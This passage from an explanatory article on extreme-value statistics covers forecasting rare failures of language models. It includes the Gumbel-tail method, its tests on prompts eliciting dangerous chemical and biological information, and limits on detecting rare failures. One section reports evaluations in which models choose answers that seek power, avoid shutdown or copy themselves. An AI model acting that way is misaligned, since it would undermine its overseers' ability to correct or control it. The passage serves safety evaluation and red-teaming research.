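where i runs from 0 to k − 1. The weights add up to 1, and none of the gaps can be negative. The method needs no estimate of ξ. Fraga Alves and Neves designed it for distributions with ξ = 0 and a finite endpoint, which they say earlier estimators had not dealt with. An earlier study of athletics records had been unable to estimate the limit for several events because ξ was close to zero. *A general estimator for the right endpoint* (2014) extends the approach to negative ξ, with an application to the ages of the oldest women.

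The estimate converges to the true endpoint as the sample grows, but it is still likely to be too low at the sample sizes evaluators collect. With m = 1,000 and k = 32, putting typical order statistics into the formula gives about 0.27 for the ordinary prompts, where the endpoint is 0.3, and about 0.89 for the example with ξ = 0, where the endpoint is 1.

### Where maximum likelihood fails

Most software fits the generalized Pareto distribution by maximum likelihood, choosing the ξ and σ that make the observed exceedances most probable. When the model holds, this is more precise than matching moments. With 50 exceedances and a ξ of −0.25, the standard error of the estimated ξ is about 0.11, compared with 0.15 for matching moments.

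The standard error formula assumes that a small change in the parameters makes only a small change in the likelihood. But when ξ is negative, the parameters also set the endpoint. Moving the endpoint just below an observed score makes that score impossible, and the likelihood drops to zero.

Whether this matters depends on how many scores lie close to the endpoint. Errors in a standard estimate from k exceedances shrink in proportion to 1/√k. If S falls like the b-th power of the distance to the endpoint, the expected number of scores within 1/√k of it is proportional to

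k × (1/√k)^b = k^(1 − b/2).

This number shrinks to zero only if b is greater than 2, that is, if ξ is above −1/2. Otherwise, some scores will be close enough to the endpoint to upset the calculation, however large the sample.

Richard Smith worked out the consequences in 1985 for a class of distributions that includes the Beta. *Indirect Statistical Inference with Guaranteed Necessity and Sufficiency* (2025) summarises the results for extreme-value models. When the shape parameter is above −1/2, maximum likelihood estimates have their usual properties. Between −1 and −1/2, an estimate generally exists but lacks those properties, and below −1 it is unlikely to exist.

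In the middle range, the endpoint is easier to estimate. The highest of k evenly spread scores typically lies within about 1/k of the endpoint, which is much closer than 1/√k. But the errors no longer follow a normal distribution, so the confidence intervals from standard software are wrong.

When the shape parameter is below −1, the density rises without limit at the endpoint, and the likelihood can be made arbitrarily large by moving the endpoint towards the highest observed score. Scores have this shape if they cluster near the ceiling, as they might for a model that usually either refuses or complies completely. Matching moments still gives an estimate because every moment of a bounded score is finite.

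Bücher and Segers (2016), in *On the maximum likelihood estimator for the Generalized Extreme-Value distribution*, found a gap in Smith's proof. Smith showed that certain averages converge at each parameter value, then treated them as converging uniformly over nearby values, which is a stronger claim. Bücher and Segers give a new proof for the limiting distribution of maxima and confirm that −1/2 is the boundary. One of their conditions requires the probability of a score within ε of the endpoint to shrink faster than ε², so b must again be greater than 2.

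### The end of the scale and the end of the data

The grader's rules set the top of the scale at 1, which an evaluator knows in advance. The evaluator has to estimate the right endpoint of the data, which depends on the system and the prompts and is 0.3 for the ordinary prompts.

Fixing the model's endpoint at the known ceiling leaves only one parameter to estimate. If the ceiling is 1, then σ = −ξ(1 − u), and the average exceedance alone determines ξ. This is reasonable if some answers score close to 1 and seem to belong to the same tail as the rest.

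Forcing the endpoint to 1 makes the fit much worse for the ordinary prompts. With the threshold at 0.197, it gives ξ ≈ −0.03 and a one-in-a-million score of 0.41, while the true value is 0.294. The model now allows scores above 0.9, but it gives them a probability of about 10^(−34), which is too small to be a useful warning of severe failures.

An estimated endpoint well below 1 does not prove safety, because a rare kind of prompt may have produced none of the exceedances. The endpoint, like the failure rate, depends on the grader. If a new rubric gave the worst ordinary answers 0.6 instead of 0.3, the endpoint would double.

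### When scores come in steps

Both theorems need the upper tail to be reasonably smooth. Leadbetter, Lindgren and Rootzén gave the exact requirement in a 1983 book on extremes. As x approaches the right endpoint, the probability of scoring exactly x has to become negligible compared with the probability of scoring x or more:

P(X = x)/P(X ≥ x) → 0.

Jumps in the survival function are therefore harmless if they become small enough relative to the tail that remains. A large share of refusals scored 0 doesn't matter because those scores are at the opposite end of the scale from the tail. The model that refuses 95 per cent of prompts, and whose other scores are spread evenly, has ξ = −1, just as it would without the refusals.

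An atom at the right endpoint violates the condition, because the probability of scoring exactly the endpoint equals the probability of scoring at least the endpoint. Any score with a finite number of levels has such an atom at its highest attainable level. If a share π of cases reaches that level, the highest of m scores equals it with probability 1 − (1 − π)^m, which tends to 1 as m grows. No rescaling of the highest score can then produce one of the three limiting distributions.

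Extreme-value theory can also fail for counts without an upper limit. *Oscillations for order statistics of some discrete processes* (2020) shows that the highest of many Poisson counts is very likely to be one of two values. *Discrete Extremes* (2017) develops discrete versions of the extreme-value models for such data, but they apply only to quantities with no maximum, so they don't cover rubric marks.

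With yes/no grades, every failure scores 1, so for any threshold between 0 and 1 all the exceedances are equal, their variance is zero and the formula for ξ divides by zero. The evaluator can count failures and put a confidence interval around the rate, or use the rule of three if there are no failures. Extrapolation needs a finer measurement of the same behaviour, such as the probability that each prompt produces a failure.

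Rubrics with a few levels offer slightly more. *Minimization I.I.D. Prophet Inequality via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) describes how some discrete distributions that fail the condition can be treated as rounded versions of continuous ones that meet it. An evaluator could do the same with StrongREJECT scores, which come in steps of one eighth, by reading a score of 0.875 as anything from 0.8125 to 0.9375. The likelihood of each score is then the probability the extreme-value model assigns to its interval.

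If three levels lie above the threshold, their shares of the exceedances contain only two independent numbers, and the model has two parameters. It can usually match the shares exactly, which leaves nothing to test it against. Four levels, such as marks of 7 to 10 on Bloom's scale, leave one number for checking the fit. Rounding can also remove the tail. If a grader rounded the ordinary scores to the nearest eighth, 7 per cent of them would become exactly 0.25 and none would be higher. It is usually better to report how many answers reached each level.

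Scores that pile up at exactly 1 call for a model in two parts. Let π₁ be the share of cases in the pile and S₀ the survival function of the others. For any x below 1,

S(x) = π₁ + (1 − π₁)S₀(x).

The evaluator estimates π₁, the probability of a score of exactly 1, by counting, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution only to the high scores below 1. Once n exceeds 1/π₁, the one-in-n score is 1 regardless of the fitted tail. If none of 1,000 cases scores 1, π₁ could still be as high as 0.3 per cent by the rule of three, so an upper bound on the one-in-n score is 1 for n above about 333.

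Some scores pile up at the ceiling because of rounding. Schwarzer and Niekum tested language models that were told never to reveal a password, and found that one with 8 billion parameters was almost certain to leak it on many prompts. They computed each prompt's leak probability directly from the model's output probabilities. With enough decimal places, this method can distinguish 0.999 from 0.999999, but both would get the top mark on a rubric.

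Estimating the elicitation probability p from 100 sampled answers limits the estimates to multiples of 0.01 and adds noise that can be mistaken for a tail. Suppose that each of 1,000 prompts has a p of exactly 0.001. In 100 samples each, about 905 prompts will show no bad answers, about 91 will show one, and four or five will show two or more. The highest estimate will therefore usually be 0.02, twenty times the true value. A curve fitted to the highest estimates would describe only sampling noise.

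Sampling noise also makes the endpoint harder to locate. If a prompt's true p is 0.3, an estimate from 100 samples has about a 1 in 80 chance of exceeding 0.4, so the estimates can extend well past the highest true probability.

If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, computing p exactly avoids both problems. Otherwise, the evaluator can draw new samples for the prompts with the highest estimates and discard the old samples, which are biased because they were used to choose those prompts. With 10,000 new samples, the standard error for a p of 0.3 falls from 0.046 to 0.0046. The evaluator can also model the counts directly as binomial, with p following a smooth distribution across prompts. This accounts for the noise but requires assuming the shape of that distribution near its top.

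## Forecasting the worst prompt with the Gumbel-tail method

The shape parameter ξ is hard to estimate from a few dozen high scores, and coarse rubric marks may have no smooth tail to fit. The Gumbel-tail method, which Jones and colleagues proposed in February 2025, avoids both problems. It assumes a shape for the tail instead of estimating one, and it scores each prompt by its elicitation probability p, which can take any value between 0 and 1. The method aims to forecast the highest p among n deployment prompts from a much smaller evaluation set of m prompts, even if none of the m prompts produced a bad answer.

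### The elicitation score

Jones and colleagues convert each p to an elicitation score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

The inner part, −log p, falls from infinity at p = 0 to zero at p = 1. Taking a second logarithm maps this range onto the whole number line, and the outer minus sign means that a higher ψ is worse.

| p | ψ |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | −2.63 |
| 0.001 | −1.93 |
| 0.01 | −1.53 |
| 0.1 | −0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 |
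| 0.9 | 2.25 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 |

The new scale compresses small probabilities and spreads out those near 1. Raising p from one in a million to one in a thousand increases ψ by only 0.7, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.999 increases ψ by 4.7.

### Fitting and extending the line

The method assumes that for high enough ψ, the logarithm of the survival function is a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

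The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. The evaluator finds a and b by estimating S at each of the ten highest elicitation scores and fitting a line by least squares. Jones and colleagues do not state how they estimate S, but Schwarzer and Niekum found that the points in Jones and colleagues' first figure match i/(m + 1) for the i-th highest score. With m = 1,000, the ten estimates of S range from about one in 1,000 to one in 100.

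The one-in-n elicitation score Q(n) is the value of ψ at which S equals 1/n. Substituting it into the line gives −log n = aQ(n) + b, so

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The evaluator then converts Q(n) back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))). The line before the paper's equation 5 leads to the formula above, so the −b in that equation should be +b.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a ψ above −1.5 and one in 1,000 has a ψ above −1.0. These scores correspond to p = 0.011 and p = 0.066. The line through the two points has slope a = −4.605 and intercept b = −11.513. Each tenfold increase in n raises Q(n) by 0.5, which gives the following forecasts.

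| n | Q(n) | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | −1.0 | 0.066 |
| 10,000 | −0.5 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2.0 | 0.87 |

An evaluation whose worst prompt succeeds about 7 per cent of the time thus leads to a forecast that one prompt in a million will succeed more than half the time. With the sign as printed, the forecast at one in a million would be 0.996, and the line would miss the two points that define it.

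Ten scores give only a rough estimate of the slope. Even if the tail is exactly straight, any unbiased estimate of the rise in ψ per tenfold increase in n has a standard error of at least a third of the true rise. If we keep the one-in-1,000 score at −1.0 and change the rise from 0.5 to 0.33 or 0.67, the forecast for one in a million becomes 0.37 or 0.69.

### Three forecasts from one line

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. One is the worst-query risk, the highest p among n deployment prompts, which they forecast as the one-in-n value of p. The actual highest p varies between deployments. In the worked example, it would fall between about 0.46 and 0.73 in nine out of ten deployments of a million prompts, even if the evaluator knew the line exactly.

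The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose p exceeds a threshold τ. To forecast it, the evaluator uses the line to find the n at which the forecast p equals τ, then takes 1/n. In the example, the forecast frequency is about one prompt in 540,000 for τ = 0.5 and about one in 3.2 billion for τ = 0.9.

Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one bad answer from n prompts. It depends on the whole distribution of p, so Jones and colleagues estimate it by simulation. For each deployment prompt, they draw a random position in the distribution. If the position is in the top 1/m, beyond the range the evaluation set covers, they take p from the fitted line. Otherwise, they use the p observed at that position.

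In the example, the top 0.1 per cent of prompts have an average p of about 0.12. A deployment of 10,000 prompts would include about ten of them, which alone give about a 69 per cent chance of at least one bad answer. The forecast p for the worst prompt in a deployment of that size is only 0.19.

### What the line assumes about p

A straight line on the ψ scale implies a particular kind of bounded tail on the original scale. Let c = −a, so that c is positive. Taking exponentials of both sides of the line gives

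S = e^b × e^(−cψ).

Since ψ = −log(−log p), e^(−ψ) is just −log p. The share of prompts with an elicitation probability above p is therefore

S = e^b × (−log p)^c.

Close to the top of the scale, −log p is almost equal to 1 − p. If δ is a small distance below 1, then

P(elicitation probability > 1 − δ) ≈ e^b × δ^c.

This is the bounded power-law tail of a Beta distribution, with ξ = −1/c and a right endpoint of exactly 1. In the worked example, c is 4.605 and ξ is about −0.22. The Gumbel-tail method therefore assumes a shape parameter of zero for ψ but a negative shape parameter for p. It fixes the endpoint at 1, so the data determine only how quickly prompts thin out near it.

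Every forecast therefore approaches 1 as n grows, whatever the evaluator observes. The method assumes, but does not show, that some prompt will almost always succeed if enough people try. This assumption is wrong for the ordinary prompts in the made-up system, whose scores never exceed 0.3. If we treat their scores as elicitation probabilities and draw a line through the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 values, the forecast for the one-in-a-million value is 0.36, while the true value is 0.294. The forecast for the one-in-a-billion value is 0.45.

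The assumption also requires the same power of −log p to hold from the small values of p, where evaluators usually fit the line, up to 1. At those small values, −log p is very different from 1 − p, and knowing that the endpoint is 1 does not guarantee that the same power holds across the whole range.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of scale. Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), are another common transformation that spreads the range from 0 to 1 over the number line, and a straight line in log-odds also implies a power-law tail that ends at 1. But a straight line in log-odds through the two points of the worked example gives a one-in-a-million forecast of 0.94 instead of 0.55. The two scales agree near 1 but differ near 0, where the data are.

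### Reasons to expect a Gumbel tail

Jones and colleagues motivate the straight line by an analogy with training. A language model's average −log p on test text tends to fall as a power of the compute used to train it. Picking the prompt with the highest p out of n is also a form of optimisation, so they suggest that the −log p of that prompt may fall as a power of n, which is equivalent to its ψ rising in a straight line with log n.

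The analogy is weak support for the straight line. Training changes the model, whereas drawing more prompts only samples more of a fixed distribution. The training result is also about an average over many texts, not a single extreme like the forecast. The suggested relationship nearly restates the straight line it is meant to justify. Some training laws, including one DeepMind published in 2022, contain a floor below which the loss cannot fall. A similar floor here would keep p below 1 for every prompt, so the line would eventually bend.

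Their other argument uses the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. They argue that if the maximum of ψ approaches a Gumbel distribution, log S is approximately linear for high scores. But the theorem allows two other limits. Even a Gumbel limit guarantees only that log S is nearly linear over short stretches of the tail, and a forecast has to extend the line over a long stretch.

The forecast can be too high even when maxima approach a Gumbel distribution, as they do for a normal distribution. If ψ is normal with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a straight line through the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 scores gives a one-in-a-million p of 0.26, while the true value is 0.15. The line overshoots because log S curves downwards.

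The better argument for the method is empirical. Jones and colleagues plotted the highest elicitation scores against log n and found that many of the curves, though not all, were close to straight once n was large enough. Testing is needed to show whether they stay straight long enough to be useful.

### Tests on requests for dangerous information

The main experiments use 19 questions about dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each question, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 prompts to elicit the answer. They removed any prompt that contained the answer's key word, since a real attacker would not know it.

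They measured p in three ways:

- **Fixed sentence:** the probability that the model gives one particular sentence containing the answer. A single pass through the model is enough to compute this, but it misses every other wording.
- **Key word:** the probability of the key word, given the part of the sentence before it. These probabilities are higher, but an attacker could exploit them only by writing the start of the model's answer.
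- **Repeated sampling:** the share of sampled answers that contain the key word anywhere. This is closest to what a developer wants to know, and by far the most expensive.

The researchers tested each forecast by splitting the prompts into an evaluation set of 100 to 1,000 and a separate deployment set of 10,000 to 90,000, then comparing the forecast with the highest p in the deployment set. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

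The comparison method, called log-normal, fits a normal distribution to all the elicitation scores and calculates the expected maximum of n draws. It uses every score, so the ordinary prompts largely determine its forecast of the extremes. The table gives the average error of both methods in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Measure of p | Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
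|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Key word | Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Fixed sentence | Aggregate risk, m = 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For worst-query risk, the Gumbel-tail method's error of 1.7 means its forecasts were off by a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for the log-normal method. The Gumbel-tail error fell by 0.68 on average as the evaluation set grew from m = 100 to m = 1,000, while the log-normal error barely changed. Measured as simple differences in probability, all the average errors were below 0.02, but this is unimpressive because the probability of any one exact sentence is tiny.

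The Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk was too low 34 per cent of the time, and the log-normal forecast 72 per cent of the time. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail method forecasts the one-in-n value, which the highest of n independent values exceeds 63 per cent of the time, so even exact forecasts would be too low in 63 per cent of tests. The 34 per cent rate therefore indicates a stronger upward bias than a comparison with the 50 per cent that Jones and colleagues expect from an unbiased method would suggest.

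The behaviour-frequency tests used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and 1,000 random evaluation sets for each substance. Jones and colleagues made forecasts only when fewer than one prompt in m exceeded the threshold, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. As m rose from 100 to 1,000, the Gumbel-tail error fell from 0.84 to 0.76, while the log-normal error rose from 3.31 to 4.04. The log-normal method did so badly because a modest underestimate of the highest probabilities produces a very large underestimate of how many prompts exceed a threshold.

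Averaging the forecasts from all the random evaluation sets roughly halved the Gumbel-tail error, to 0.38, so much of the error in a single forecast must come from which prompts happened to be in the evaluation set. But a developer has only one evaluation set, and a developer with 1,000 would do better to combine them and extrapolate less.

For aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulated deployments of 10,000 to 500,000 prompts. They had only 100,000 prompts per substance, so they sampled with replacement, and the largest deployments contained many repeats. They note that this slightly understates the true risk, because a real deployment of that size would include prompts more extreme than any in their collection.

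### Two figures for accuracy within a factor of ten

In the paper, 86 per cent of forecasts of worst-query risk from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within one order of magnitude of the truth, meaning between a tenth of the true value and ten times it. Across all evaluation and deployment sizes, including evaluation sets of only 100 prompts, the figure was 72 per cent. Jones and colleagues quote the 86 per cent figure in a summary on Anthropic's website.

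The higher figure comes from favourable conditions. An evaluation set of 900 is near the top of the range they tested, and the published errors at n = 90,000 are the lowest, or almost the lowest, at every evaluation size. With m = 100, for example, the average error is 2.25 at n = 60,000 and 1.33 at n = 90,000. Longer forecasts should be harder, so this fall probably comes more from the data than from the method. One possible cause is that removing prompts with the key word left fewer than 90,000 for some substances, and the longest test then excluded those substances.

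Neither percentage measures how large the misses were. If 72 per cent of forecasts were wrong by at most one power of ten and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 2,500.

Whether a forecast within a factor of ten is accurate enough also depends on the size of the risk. If the true p is one in a billion, a forecast of one in 100 million leads to the same decision. If the true p is 0.5, any forecast of 0.05 or more counts as a success, although a developer might treat 0.05 and 0.5 very differently.

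### Tests with sampled answers

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller repeated-sampling test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They kept only the substances for which no prompt in an initial sample of 100 reached a p of 0.5. They then sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 answers where fewer than ten prompts had produced any bad answer. The method needs at least ten prompts with a p above zero, because ψ is minus infinity when p is zero.

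For deployments of 1,000 to 10,000 prompts, the Gumbel-tail forecast had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten. Assuming that the worst deployment prompt would be no worse than the worst evaluation prompt gave an error of 0.47. Measured as a difference in probability, the forecast's error was 0.172 according to the main text and 0.12 according to the appendix, compared with 0.29 for the simpler assumption.

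The most useful cases are those in which p stayed below 0.5 in evaluation but exceeded it in deployment. In these cases, the Gumbel-tail forecast was above 0.5 three times out of four. The simple assumption can never give this warning, and its average error was 0.57. However, the paper does not report the rate of false alarms (forecasts above 0.5 when the worst deployment prompt stayed below it), so a developer cannot tell how seriously to take a warning.

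Sampling noise inflates the highest estimates on both sides of this comparison. The test therefore measures how well the method predicts the highest estimate, which is easier than predicting the highest true probability. The keyword check adds another error because it would count a refusal that mentions the word.

### Tests on misaligned choices

The other experiments involve no attacker. A system prompt is a developer's standing instructions to a model, for example to act as a legal assistant with a friendly tone. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts by combining 21 fields of work, 15 tones and several levels of detail. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 107 questions, each with two possible answers, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Here p is the probability that the model picks the misaligned answer under a given system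 prompt.

Across all the questions, the forecast differed from the actual highest p by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. In their summary for Anthropic, Jones and colleagues describe the error as 2.5 times lower. But many of these questions needed no forecast, because some system prompt in the evaluation set had already pushed p above 0.5. On the remaining questions, the average error was 0.14 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.18 for the log-normal method, a much smaller advantage.

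When they combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods were about equally accurate. The Gumbel-tail method's error was slightly larger when measured as a difference in probability (0.07 against 0.06) and slightly smaller when measured in powers of ten (0.10 against 0.14). The method was far better at forecasting how many system prompts would push p above 0.5, with an error of 1.05 powers of ten against 4.10.

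These results show that the method can work without deliberately harmful prompts. They are weaker evidence of what a model would do, because a model that picks option A in a quiz may act differently when it has a real task and the means to carry it out. Jones and colleagues give the same caveat.

### Choosing between attackers

Forecasts can also help red-teamers, who try to make a system fail, choose between generating prompts with a cheap model and with a better one that costs 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. The cheap model produces more prompts for the same money, so its worst prompt may be worse than the better model's, even if its typical prompt is not.

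In 223 such comparisons between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the forecasts picked the right model 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always picking the more common winner. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time. Jones and colleagues also noticed that the forecasts tended to be too high, and that this error grew the further they extended. A normal distribution of ψ would produce this pattern, because its tail curves downwards.

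### From 90,000 prompts to a billion

None of these tests comes close to the scale of a real deployment, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts would mean scoring a billion prompts. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most about three powers of ten. They argue that going further needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six powers of ten, while going from 1,000 to 90,000 covers about two. Over three times the distance, an error in the slope would lead to about three times the error on that plot, and any curvature in the tail would also have a larger effect.

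The evaluation and deployment prompts in the tests also came from the same generator, whereas real users change their habits and attackers adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues leave such shifts to later work. They suggest that developers could build evaluation sets from past usage and keep updating the forecast after release, using the highest p so far as a running measure of how close the system is to failure.

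The tested models all date from 2024. This matters more for measuring p than for the statistics. Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the probability of a fixed sentence then depends on that reasoning. A single pass no longer gives this probability, so an evaluator would have to average over many samples of reasoning or sample whole answers instead.

### Later tests and uses

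Later researchers have tried to estimate p with less computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* replaces the fixed sentence with a sampling method that covers any harmful answer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* suggests that its precise estimates could be used as inputs to the forecast. Jones and colleagues had already proposed a simpler way to reduce computation, by stopping sampling early for prompts unlikely to be among the ten highest.

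In the main independent test, Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and found that its forecasts were too low for all eleven open models they tried.

Other recent methods estimate rare probabilities without extrapolating along a line. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) review several of them in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* and identify the Gumbel-tail method as the one that extrapolates.

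No AI laboratory appears to have published a Gumbel-tail forecast as part of a decision to release a model. OpenAI has instead begun using a form of direct counting in its safety review before release, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the technique in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next answer and count the failures. Their forecast failure rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, though one was too low by a factor of 21.

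Williams and colleagues set a detection threshold of about 0.003 per cent, or one answer in 33,000, for new kinds of misbehaviour. By the rule of three, that is the highest failure rate compatible with finding no failures in 100,000 answers. A Gumbel-tail forecast from the same conversations could in principle cover rarer failures, but estimating p from 100 answers to each of 100,000 conversations would require generating and grading 10 million answers.

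## When extreme-value models miss the failures

A forecast of the worst deployment case extrapolates from the highest evaluation scores. It assumes that the evaluation cases are independent draws from the mix of cases deployment will bring, that the upper tail has the shape the method expects, and that the evaluation set already contains cases of the kind that will score worst. The third assumption can easily fail in the made-up system, where one prompt in 10,000 scores 0.95 and the rest never exceed 0.3. A random sample of 1,000 prompts will probably include none that score 0.95, and a forecast based on that sample can be far too low.

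### What a forecast has to assume

Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They suggest that using data from a beta test could bring the two closer, but note that it would not cover changes over time. Public benchmarks are less like deployment queries than beta-test data would be. Kaur found that benchmark prompts were much more similar to one another than to real user queries, which also casts doubt on whether the prompts are independent.

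An evaluator can partly check the assumed shape by plotting the highest scores, but only over the observed range. Schwarzer and Niekum list normal, lognormal, Pareto and bounded tails among those that break the straight-line assumption.

It is harder to check whether the evaluation set contains the worst kind of case. The theorem behind the generalized Pareto distribution applies above a high enough threshold, and in the made-up system no threshold below 0.3 is high enough. Only one prompt in 10,000 scores above 0.3, so an evaluator who wanted 50 such scores to fit would need about 500,000 prompts. With 50 failures, the evaluator could already estimate the failure rate to within about a third of its true value by counting, and would need the model only for rarer failures.

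### A limit on any method that uses only the scores

Choosing a better model does not solve this problem. Suppose two systems have the same distribution of ordinary scores, but one also has a rare kind of prompt that makes up a share ε of cases and causes all its severe failures. An evaluator applies a test to m independent scores from a system and raises an alarm if the result looks bad. The test can be an outlier rule, a fitted tail or any other method that uses only the scores. Let α be the test's false-alarm rate, the probability of an alarm for the system without the rare prompts.

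The probability that the m cases include no rare prompt is (1 − ε)^m. When that happens, the scores follow exactly the same distribution as scores from the other system, so the probability of an alarm is α. When the sample does include a rare prompt, the probability of an alarm is at most 1. Therefore

P(alarm) ≤ (1 − ε)^m α + 1 − (1 − ε)^m.

With ε at one in 10,000, m at 1,000 and α at 5 per cent, the limit is 0.905 × 0.05 + 0.095, or 14 per cent.

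| Cases (m) | Highest possible detection probability at α = 5% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 14.0% |
| 10,000 | 65.1% |
| 30,000 | 95.3% |

In the made-up system, a crude rule reaches the 14 per cent limit exactly. It raises an alarm at any score above 0.3 and otherwise raises one at random 5 per cent of the time. The random alarms carry no information, so only the 9.5 per cent chance of seeing a failure is useful. Accepting more false alarms does not help much either. To detect the rare kind of failure 95 per cent of the time with 1,000 prompts, a test would have to give false alarms for more than 94 per cent of systems that lack it.

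Forecasts face the same limit as estimates of the tail index. If the sample contains no rare prompt, a method that is usually accurate for one system will usually be wrong about the other. Jones and colleagues suggest that future methods could model whether the evaluation set captures the tail, but by this argument such a model would need information other than the scores.

Every way around this limit requires information from outside the evaluation. For example, an evaluator might know from other systems that models with a rare weakness also tend to score a little higher on ordinary prompts. The two systems in the proof would then have different ordinary scores, and near misses would be evidence about the weakness. The Gumbel-tail method relies on a link of this kind. Whether the link exists depends on how models fail, which an evaluator cannot determine from the scores of one evaluation.

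### The fits with and without a failure

If the 1,000 prompts include no failure, both extreme-value methods give precise estimates that are far too low. The generalized Pareto fit to the typical highest 50 scores estimates a ceiling of about 0.295. The Gumbel-tail line estimates a score of 0.36 for the worst prompt in a million, when the true score is 0.95, and puts the share of prompts above 0.9 at about 10^(−32), when the true share is one in 10,000.

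One failure in the sample changes everything. Suppose the highest 50 scores consist of 49 ordinary ones, with their usual mean and variance, and one score of 0.95. The average amount by which they exceed the threshold of 0.197 rises from 0.0218 to 0.0364, and the variance rises from 0.0003 to 0.0108. Matching moments then gives

ξ = ½(1 − 0.0364²/0.0108) ≈ +0.44 and σ ≈ 0.0205.

The fitted tail is now a power law with no upper limit. Under this fit, one case in 15,000 would score above 1, the top of the scale, and one in a million would score above about 5.5. The estimate of 0.44 for ξ is also close to the highest possible, since matching moments cannot give a value above 0.5 when the ratio of the squared mean to the variance is never negative.

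The Gumbel-tail line cannot go above 1, but it becomes just as misleading. When the other nine places hold typical ordinary scores, its forecast for the worst prompt in a million rises from 0.36 to 0.9999999.

| | No failure in 1,000 | One failure in 1,000 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Pareto: one-in-a-million score | 0.291 | 5.5 | 0.95 |
| Gumbel-tail line: one-in-a-million score | 0.36 | 0.9999999 | 0.95 |
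| Generalized Pareto: share above 0.9 | 0 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Gumbel-tail line: share above 0.9 | 10^(−32) | 1 in 700 | 1 in 10,000 |

The figure of one in 11,000 is close to the true rate only by luck. The fitted curve smoothly joins two unrelated groups of prompts, and its height at 0.9 depends on the spread of the ordinary scores, which has nothing to do with how often failures occur. Counting the failures reflects the uncertainty better. One failure in 1,000 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate from about one in 40,000 to one in 180, which is wide but contains the true rate.

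### An earlier dispute about image classifiers

Machine-learning researchers argued over a similar problem in 2018. Weng and colleagues, whose work Schwarzer and Niekum cite as an earlier use of extreme-value theory, asked how much an attacker must change an image to make a neural network misclassify it. Suppose the network scores the correct label 0.5 higher than a rival, and small changes to the image reduce that margin by at most 2 units per unit of change. The attacker then needs a change of at least 0.5/2, or 0.25.

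The steepest slope is usually unknown. Weng and colleagues measured the slope at many random points near the image, grouped the measurements into batches, and fitted the bounded extreme-value distribution to the highest value from each batch. They used the estimated endpoint of that distribution as the steepest slope, and called the resulting estimate of the smallest harmful change the CLEVER score.

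Ian Goodfellow objected that an estimated bound is not guaranteed to hold. Some networks have slopes near zero almost everywhere, with sudden jumps in between, for instance because they round their inputs. Random points nearly always miss the jumps, so the fitted endpoint is far too low and the network looks far more robust than it is. If the slope in the example were 100 in a small region the sample missed, a change of 0.005 could be enough to cause a failure.

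Weng and colleagues replied later that year with an extension of the method. When a network processes its input in a way that hides the slopes, the extended version calculates them using a smooth approximation of that processing. This deals with a known source of hidden jumps, but the evaluator has to know which part of the network to replace and could not identify it from the sampled slopes alone.

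### Noise, curvature and missing kinds

For the Gumbel-tail method, Schwarzer and Niekum work out which parts of a forecast's error come from each broken assumption. They compare the forecast with the highest score in a deployment of n cases, and use as their unit the local slope s. This is the amount by which the one-in-n score rises when n grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, measured at n = m. For smooth tails close to exponential,

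forecast − highest deployment score ≈ rank term + curvature term − occupancy term.

The rank term is the error that remains even if the tail is perfectly straight. It arises because the method assigns the highest of m scores a rarity of one in m + 1, although that score's true rarity varies from sample to sample. In units of s, this error has the same distribution for every model.

The rank term is positive on average for a line through ten scores. The average error grows from 0.28 s when the deployment is twice the size of the evaluation to 0.79 s at ten times, 1.5 s at 100 times and 2.3 s at 1,000 times. Schwarzer and Niekum confirmed these values with a million simulated evaluations.

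The fitting procedure contributes in two ways. The highest score is on average about 1.8 times rarer than its assigned position, while the tenth highest is placed almost correctly, so the plotted points lie too close together and the line rises too fast. The procedure also regresses log rarity on score and then solves for the score, which makes the line even steeper.

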